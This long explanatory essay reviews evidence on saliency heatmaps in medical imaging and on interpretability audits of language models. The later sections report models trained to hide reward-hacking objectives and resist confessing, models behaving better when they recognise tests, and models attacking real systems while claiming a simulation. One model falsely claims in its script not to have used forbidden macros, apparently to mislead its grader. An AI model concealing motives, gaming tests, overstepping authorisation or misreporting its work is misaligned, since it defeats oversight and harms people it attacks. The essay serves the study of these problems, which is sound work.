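In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants first saw 12 similar examples and the network's results on them. Half also saw heatmaps of the examples, made with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the network's score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

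Participants who saw heatmaps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's results, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.045) but is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. The network detected an animal, rightly or wrongly, in ten of the 14, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%.

Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they foresaw 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. The heatmaps did change what people noticed, as those who saw them talked more about ears, legs and outlines, and less about backgrounds and colour. But blur or poor lighting may also affect a network, and a heatmap cannot highlight such properties of the whole image. It also shows little when a network misses an animal,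 because there is little evidence to highlight.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of heatmap. Each of the 166 participants, graduates in information or communication technology, saw only one kind. For 12 object classes, they estimated how often a network classified that class correctly, then predicted whether it would classify six particular images correctly.

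| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical scores on which the method did best (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM helped people most, although its advantage over guided backpropagation on single images was not statistically significant. Participants trusted all three methods about equally. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether even Grad-CAM was better than having no heatmap.

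Guided backpropagation did best on the mathematical scores, although its heatmaps had stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights. Kares and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps with higher scores helped people make better estimates of the network's accuracy. Only two scores were related to performance in the expected direction without contrary results. One measures how far the network's confidence falls when the brightest pixels disappear, and the other how much of the highlighting lies on the object. Some relationships went in the opposite direction. For example, people did better with heatmaps that changed more when the image changed slightly, which researchers usually count as a fault. The study used only 12 classes, so some of these relationships may reflect how hard particular classes were to judge. Still, the results give little reason to think mathematical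 scores can replace experiments with people.

Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on pictures of what a feature map in a network responds to. They showed people images that strongly activated one feature map, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Some of these images were synthetic, made by the search method behind feature visualisation, and others were ordinary photographs, included as a simple baseline. People chose correctly 82% of the time with the synthetic images, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With the photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and were also faster and more confident. People could therefore have learned more about the feature map by searching a collection of photographs for the ones that activated it most than by looking at the synthetic images.

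### Catching wrong medical advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people correct AI decisions in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model and a deliberately biased one, and half of them also saw heatmaps.

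| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to +7.2, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Even a 7.2-point gain would have made up for only part of the harm from the biased model.

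According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these heatmaps showed clinicians that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have made the models' advice easy to distrust, but the clinicians still followed it.

The best recent evidence for heatmaps comes from a 2026 breast imaging study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with both AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly moved the AI's recommendation up or down by one category on a scale of suspicion.

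When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own judgement, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they made their own judgement first, it led them to change a correct answer in 33.9% of readings without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. Both error rates were about half as high with heatmaps, and a reduction of that size would be a major benefit in a clinic.

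The study had only six readers, and they saw the heatmaps last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It may matter even more that the researchers created the wrong advice by changing the network's recommendation afterward, so the heatmap probably still reflected the original answer. A radiologist might then notice that a faint heatmap did not fit a worrying recommendation. When a network makes its own mistake, the heatmap and the wrong answer come from the same calculation and may agree perfectly.

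### Do wrong answers have suspicious heatmaps?

A heatmap can help a doctor catch an AI's mistake only if it looks different from the heatmap of a correct answer. Highlighting in the wrong place would be an obvious warning sign, but Adriel Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that all seven heatmap methods they tested were worse than radiologists at locating disease in chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, and it trailed the radiologists most on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

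The Decoder reported that the researchers suspected low resolution was partly to blame. The heatmaps could be as small as 14 by 14 pixels, and software then stretched them over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. At that scale, each heatmap pixel covers an area roughly 143 X-ray pixels across, which is large enough to contain a small nodule.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, repeated the comparison with two newer models on 520 findings from the same benchmark. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area outlined by radiologists for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a *vision transformer*, an attention-based network. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, hit the area 88.8% of the time. A doctor will therefore often see highlighting in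 the wrong place even when the diagnosis is right, although, as with the brain scans, a miss does not prove that the heatmap is unfaithful.

Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether heatmaps could identify individual errors. They trained both models on X-rays from one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per model there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. Depending on the model and place, between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were false alarms. For each flag, the researchers calculated how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest:

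E = (share of the highlighting inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest fills)

If the chest fills 60% of an image and contains 90% of the highlighting, E is 1.5. If the highlighting is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. The convolutional network's median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct flags and false alarms.

A useful warning signal would usually give a correct flag a higher score than a false alarm. At the training hospital, E did so for 48.4% of such pairs, which is about chance. The model's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the cut-off, did so for 64.6%. In Vietnam, E improved to 61.8%, but confidence was still better at 68.5%.

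The improvement in Vietnam did not extend to a detector tuned in advance at the training hospital. At that hospital, once the researchers accounted for confidence, predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Vietnam, concentration was a sign of a correct prediction, so adding the heatmap measure made the detector worse.

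For the convolutional network, the mathematics helps explain why false alarms look convincing. If M(u, v) is the evidence for a disease at each position and b is a constant, the network's score is

score = b + average of M(u, v) over all positions

Grad-CAM displays the positive part of M. Suppose there are only two positions, with evidence 6 and 2, and b is 0. The score is then 4, whether disease or a harmless shadow produced that evidence. A confident false alarm requires strong evidence somewhere, usually in the chest, as with real disease.

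No radiologists used the heatmaps in this experiment, and a person might notice highlighting on the wrong part of the chest, which E would miss. But heatmaps made with LIME and SHAP gave no better warning. When the researchers kept only the half of the convolutional network's flags in the Vietnamese data with the highest confidence, the share of false alarms fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it only to 50.3%.

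### When the AI does the helping

Many studies report that people do better with heatmaps, but the people given heatmaps often get other help too, such as the AI's prediction. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The prediction therefore accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, and the further gain with the heatmap was not statistically significant. When surgeons changed a decision after seeing an explanation, 31% of the changes were for the worse.

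*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, including that experiment. Most involved heatmaps or similar methods. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that directly measured it, and improved decisions in 23 of 34. But the typical study had only about ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected people from wrong advice. Explanations helped in two of those and made matters worse in two others.

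The stronger studies had less favourable results for heatmaps. In a 2025 experiment on breast cancer, 28 clinicians diagnosed less accurately when the AI showed them where the tumour was than when it gave the simplest form of advice. Ud Din and colleagues reported that heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions in a 2023 experiment with 92 radiologists, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. The researchers had drawn those heatmaps by hand, so the result concerns how people respond to highlighting rather than how well any particular method generates heatmaps.

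*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) found that physicians made more false diagnoses with heatmaps than with any other type of explanation it tested. They made the fewest with a box around the abnormality combined with a written report, but 32% of those diagnoses were still false. The ranking is uncertain because each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per type of explanation.

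Results in a 2024 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) show a trade-off between average accuracy and correcting the AI's mistakes. Physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice and either an explanation of the individual image or a general explanation of how the AI reached its decisions. When the advice was right, their accuracy was 92.8% with image-specific explanations and 85.3% with general ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. If the AI were right 80% of the time, image-specific explanations would give higher overall accuracy (79% compared with 73%), but physicians would still be wrong in about three quarters of the cases where the AI was wrong.

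Highlighting may also work partly as a placebo. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews with the help of an AI. Some saw heatmaps of the words that mattered to the AI, and others saw words highlighted at random. Both kinds of highlighting improved people's decisions. Random highlighting reveals nothing about the AI's reasons, but it can make people trust the AI more, which helps whenever the AI is more accurate than they are. An experiment without a random heatmap cannot separate this effect from the benefit of understanding the AI's reasons.

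### Who might still benefit

Defenders of heatmaps reply that developers may benefit even if doctors and patients do not. The shortcuts researchers have found with heatmaps, such as the tag in the horse photographs, support this. So does a small experiment by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016. They deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

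The same students answered both times, and Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the classifier was simple and its flaw obvious. Still, the students make a useful comparison with Jabbour's clinicians, because both groups saw explanations that revealed an irrelevant cue, but the students were judging a model while the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. A developer can also look at many heatmaps and then edit the images to test a suspicion, whereas a clinician usually has to decide after seeing one.

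Some results also suggest that heatmaps help with particular medical tasks, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy on 912 images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. They had already assessed the same images without it, so a second look may explain part of the gain. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who already had another kind of explanation scored 81.7% with heatmaps and 75% without. The p-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the test was one-sided, which makes an improvement easier to detect. Pesapane's result remains the best support for this defence. Repeating that study with mistakes the network made by itself would show how far the result extends.

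Another defence of heatmaps is that people need training to read them. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating, which is plausible for a picture that resembles a medical scan but means something different. However, brief instruction may not be enough. Participants in Kares and colleagues' study read a guide, passed a comprehension test and practised on two examples. Over 96% then felt they understood how to use the heatmaps, but participants still misjudged more than a third of the images. The study had no untrained group, so the instruction may have helped somewhat.

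In Pesapane's experiment, the least experienced radiologists benefited most from heatmaps. When the advice came first, they followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. However, the experiment had only two radiologists at each level of experience, and experience with mammograms is not the same as training in heatmaps.

Heatmaps may also work better alongside other explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students on 80 images each, with heatmaps, written explanations, both or neither. Written explanations alone made people rely on the AI too much, but combining them with heatmaps was the most useful. The benefit depended on whether the explanation was as reliable as the advice. People did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors.

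Timing is easier to change. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a study of skin images published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found that people relied more on an AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own opinion. The clinicians in the study did best when they saw only the prediction. Pesapane also recommends that radiologists read a scan unaided and record their judgement before they see the AI's answer. In his own experiment, however, this offered little protection by itself. Without heatmaps, wrong advice misled the radiologists almost as often when they had judged the scan first (33.9%) as when they had not (36.1%).

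## Does looking inside find what outside testing misses?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's advice can recheck the scan, but someone who suspects a language model of having a hidden motive has no similar evidence to check, and asking the model may produce a false denial. To test methods for finding hidden motives, researchers train a model to have a secret and ask investigators to find it without being told what it is. They can then compare investigators who only talk to the model with those who can also inspect its activations or training data.

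### A chatbot that exploited its grader

Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known of these contests in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Their chatbot exploited a weakness in a common training method. Developers often train a chatbot to get high scores from a *reward model*, a second network that scores its answers. If the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to some kinds of answers, the chatbot can do well by producing them.

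Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same chatbot, explain how it acquired its motive. Its training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the chatbot to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

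It is easy to notice when a chatbot puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, but hard to find the one motive behind dozens of such oddities. Four teams tried to do this without knowing how researchers had trained the chatbot. The three that succeeded could use its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

The result suggests that talking to the chatbot was not enough. It doesn't establish that looking inside the network made the difference, because the winning teams also had the training data. Someone who searches that data for "reward model" can find the invented study without inspecting any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judge that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access".

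A follow-up by Trenton Bricken and colleagues suggests the same thing. They had AI agents audit the chatbot with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks activations into nameable features. The agents succeeded only when the autoencoder's own training data included the documents about the invented study, so the autoencoder may have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They used only general text to train a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into English, and a sparse autoencoder. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original contest. It won if its report established that the chatbot knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

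When the investigator had none of the chatbot's training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, according to Anthropic. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a reward model's mistakes. In a typical win, the investigator prompted an odd reply, translated the activations behind it into text, and found the habit described there as one of the "known reward model biases". The activations evidently contained information that the chatbot's answers did not reveal.

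Even so, about six in seven of these audits failed. Repeating them would help. If each audit independently had a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one in ten would succeed is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

With a 3% chance per audit, it would be 26%. But somebody would still have to recognise the one correct report among ten.

The researchers also knew to read activations just before the middle of the network, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. The output of natural language autoencoders trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the network often mentioned particular habits but not the motive. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have to try several layers. The researchers had also revised an earlier grading rule because it gave too little credit for evidence from activations, although they checked the new rule against 22 reports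 they had graded by hand.

The natural language autoencoder raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the chatbot's training data. But agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented study, did better than agents with all the data. They often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help them further. The agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected the problem to have started there. Searching the right part of the training data can be more useful than reading activations for a developer who has that data.

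### Fifty-six models with hidden habits

Testing a single chatbot gives little basis for choosing between methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each habit through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two different methods, which produced four models per habit.

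The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

Three of the outside tools change how the model produces text. *Prefilling* forces the model to start its reply with words the investigator chose. *User sampling* makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. *Text completion* makes it continue raw text without the chat format. By themselves, these tools were no better than ordinary chat, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. They became much more effective when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them.

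| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty, an internal tool | 22.3% |

The five internal tools did best on models that had learned their habits from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty was particularly harmful because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false confessions.

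Internal tools sometimes revealed a habit that ordinary chat missed. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For one version, the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government pointed to topics to ask about. However, prefilling and text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when used with a helper.

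Another habit was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find it. User sampling with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies.

Part of the problem was that the investigator didn't follow up on relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were directly relevant, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert or a stronger model might have understood the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable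 agents may need less help with their tools. The benchmark came out before the natural language autoencoder, so it doesn't show how that tool would have ranked.

"Outside" testing also covers quite different levels of access. A person using an ordinary chat window usually cannot make the model write the user's message or continue raw text. The outside tools that performed best don't need access to the activations, but they need the developer to allow unusual kinds of query.

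The habits in AuditBench appear in conversation if someone asks the right question. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests is a harder case. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another contest in which black-box access was not enough to identify such models.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can also distort a test by behaving better than usual. This can happen because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests, misbehaves at rate m₁ when it recognises them, and misbehaves at rate m₂ when it does not. Testers will observe

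observed rate = q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₂

If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't, and recognises 95% of its tests, testers will observe misbehaviour in 0.5% of tests. They would see the same rate in a model that misbehaves 0.5% of the time everywhere. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the first model would misbehave about twenty times as often as the second.

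In 2025, Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned" model so far, but the model's test responses often included remarks that the situation looked artificial. Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rate of deception (Fortune, 2025).

The model's remarks about being tested were a good reason to suspect that it behaved differently when it recognised a test, but the results of outside testing could not settle whether it did. Discarding every test in which the model voiced suspicion would not solve the problem, because it might recognise other tests without saying so. A remark also doesn't show that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, since a well-behaved model could notice a test and act as it always does.

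Anthropic's researchers looked for features that had grown stronger during training. Some represented "fake or suspicious content", and others concerned AI safety, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. These features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to elicit blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model voiced suspicion much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

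This intervention is better evidence than the remarks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* concludes that recognition of tests became more prominent during training and influenced some of the model's behaviour even when the model did not mention it. Recognising a test might, for instance, remind the model of its ethical principles, without any plan to deceive.

The same document contains evidence against the most alarming interpretation. Whichever of these representations the researchers suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models, and usually better. In a further analysis, the features explained only a small part of the variation in whether the model misbehaved. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, added evidence from outside testing: the model's behaviour had also improved on some tests that it could not have recognised as tests, because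 they were indistinguishable from situations it could meet in real use.

The suppressed model is also an imperfect guide to how the model behaves in real use. A feature for suspicious content presumably also helps the model handle real scams, so suppressing it may remove more than the ability to recognise tests. The experiment shows that recognising tests affected some results, but it doesn't show how often the model misbehaves with ordinary users.

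Sometimes what a model says is enough to reject a test. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of tests, including the blackmail scenario. The model had clearly voiced suspicion that it was being tested in all three, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised other variants as tests without saying so. Anthropic did not need to measure that unspoken recognition to decide that the tests were not reliable evidence of real behaviour.

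Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tried to measure awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. They translated the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens of each response into text and counted the response as showing awareness if any translation mentioned a test. On a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, they found signs of awareness in 16% of responses, although the model never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In real conversations on Anthropic's website, it was below 1%.

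Nobody knows the true rate of awareness, so the researchers checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. The measure rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. They also rewrote test questions as ordinary requests, turning one multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. After the rewriting, measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven sets of tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

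The percentages are much less reliable. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens per response and would probably have found more awareness with a larger sample. On the blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than the model had openly voiced, because the sample often missed the few relevant words. It also flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations, both about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

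They also acknowledge that asking the model whether a conversation came from a test might work. But a model could lie to hide its suspicion, and even an honest one might work out the answer only after being asked.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness appeared in Claude Sonnet 5's outputs significantly more often than in those of earlier models, and that the model's internal representations largely separated tests from real use. The company had so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

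### Bias in hiring decisions

The previous examples concern tests of what a model might do. Employers already use language models to filter job applications, and testing these models with CVs that differ only in the applicant's name can measure harm directly.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such a test can also miss the harm if it is too simple. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and models with public weights. The models showed little bias in simple tests that told them not to discriminate. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

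With these details, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, despite the instructions. A 12-point gap means that for every 100 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, one group gets 12 more interviews than the other. Where a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Models could also infer race without a name. The researchers removed identifying details from CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Changing the college could also produce a gap. A college signals other things too, such as prestige, although the researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same cities.

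The models' written reasoning justified the decisions in neutral terms, so someone who read only the explanation for one rejection would have found no sign of bias. The researchers revealed the bias by comparing decisions on matched CVs, which required only black-box access.

Looking inside was useful for the repair. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for two groups, such as texts about white and Black people, and used the difference to find a direction u associated with race. They rescaled this direction to have length 1 and calculated the midpoint between the two groups along it:

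b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the groups' average activations. Whenever the model processed a CV, they moved its activation v to that midpoint:

v → v + (b − v·u)u

Suppose u = (1, 0), and the groups' averages along this direction are 3 and 1, so b is 2. Two CVs that differ only in the name might produce activations of (3, 5) and (1, 5). The edit changes both to (2, 5). Later layers then receive the same numbers for both candidates and cannot treat them differently. Real networks do not separate race from everything else this neatly, so some difference can remain.

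After the edit, the gap in interview rates was typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using separate, invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs and reduced the gap between colleges. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, because an edit based on race would probably not have removed an effect of prestige.

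The edit lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma 3 models. A cruder edit, which set the race and gender directions to zero instead of the midpoint, left some models unable to give a valid answer. An employer who rents a commercial model must rely on the developer to make such an edit.

### What Anthropic learned from its own incidents

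In September 2026 Anthropic published an inquiry into four incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had given it to them. The main question was why they continued when there was evidence that the systems were real. In July Anthropic had suggested that the models thought they were in a simulation, because they often wrote this in their chains of thought. In September it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

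In the new inquiry, researchers read the chains of thought, interrupted copies of the recorded sessions to ask the models questions, reran the models on edited copies, and inspected activations. Only the last method requires looking inside the network.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. It could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but what it had already written and done seems to have led it to a different conclusion.

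The researchers edited the record to test whether that conclusion mattered. When they added signs at one decisive point that the target was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but attacked about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

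The same method produced a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company. Without edits to the text it received, the model acted against the target in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it treated the attack as authorised. The researchers established this by changing the text, without inspecting the model's activations.

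The internal evidence was weaker. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its chain of thought. For 44 of these (19%), the natural language autoencoder produced text suggesting that the environment was real. A second tool, the *template lens*, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

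The researchers also translated activations from 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated and its actions harmless. For 103 of these answers (4%), the translations repeatedly described the model as rationalising. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a translation such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text.

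A comparison for another model had a similar weakness. An unreleased research model often answered that it would not attack a real target, then continued anyway. The researchers found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable signs in answers where the model stopped. But on the question for which Anthropic gives full figures, the model stopped in only 15 answers. If signs of rationalisation were equally common there, the chance of finding none would be

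(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 48%

Finding none in such a small group would therefore reveal little. Anthropic says the internal evidence about Mythos 5 is inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not match its internal state. The company trusts chains of thought and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

Yet a chain of thought can also mislead an automatic monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it was misled by repeated claims in the reasoning that the situation was a simulation. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

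### Monitors that read activations

That failure supports using monitors that do not depend on what a model writes. Anthropic says its interpretability research aims to find problems that are hard to see from outside, including cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one such case in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its script saying it had not. Anyone reading the script could have found the macro. The translated activations suggested a motive that the model's written output did not mention. They described the added line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

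Anthropic has used such translations in its pre-release audits of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but they take too much computing power for large-scale monitoring during training. They can also be wrong, so the company tries to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them.

It is hard to make a monitor reliable because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million involve it, and a monitor flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Such a monitor could still help people choose which conversations to read closely or rerun with edits, but if a developer let it block conversations by itself, it would interrupt thousands of innocent users.

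## Can a neural network be read like a program?

Tools for looking inside a network have so far mostly given clues that people then have to check by other means. By contrast, someone who reads a well-written program can work out what it will do in a case nobody has tried, and can see that no other part of the program interferes. Some researchers expect to read networks this way once their methods improve, while others think networks can't be read this way.

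### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried methods from brain research on a system that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, down to its 3,510 transistors. They ran three video games on it, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, and treated each game as a behaviour, as if the chip were an animal they were studying.

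Disabling any one of certain transistors in the chip stopped one game but not the others. A neuroscientist might have concluded that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specific to that game. Other transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Neither finding helped explain how the chip works, because its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game.

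The same mistake is easy to make with a network. If it fails at a task after researchers switch off a unit, the task needed that unit, but the unit may do something far more general. Still, the chip's designers could have explained it very well. Jonas and Kording showed that popular methods can miss an explanation that exists, so their study is little evidence about whether networks have one. Many interventions on networks are more specific than disabling a part. For example, researchers who swapped Texas features for California ones could predict the particular new answer, "Sacramento".

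### Is there a short explanation to find?

Nobody designed a trained network's internal parts, so there may be no account of them like the one chip designers can give of a chip. *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?*, by Timothy Lillicrap and Kording (2019), points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Those weights store information about what many kinds of object look like, and there is no reason to expect it to fit into a few sentences. In their view, the compact explanation is the training recipe, which consists of the network's design, learning rule, goal and data.

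The recipe does explain some behaviour. Mistranslated training conversations probably caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English speakers in Russian. But a recipe explains tendencies better than individual decisions. Two networks trained the same way from different random starting points can be equally accurate and still rely on different information. A refused applicant would therefore also need to know what this particular network had learned.

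Stephen Wolfram (2024) gave a more radical argument in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* He trained very simple systems of rule-following cells by changing the rules at random and keeping changes that did not worsen performance. The systems learned their tasks, but he could find no recognisable mechanism in the results. He compares training to building a wall from irregular stones that happen to fit together, instead of from bricks.

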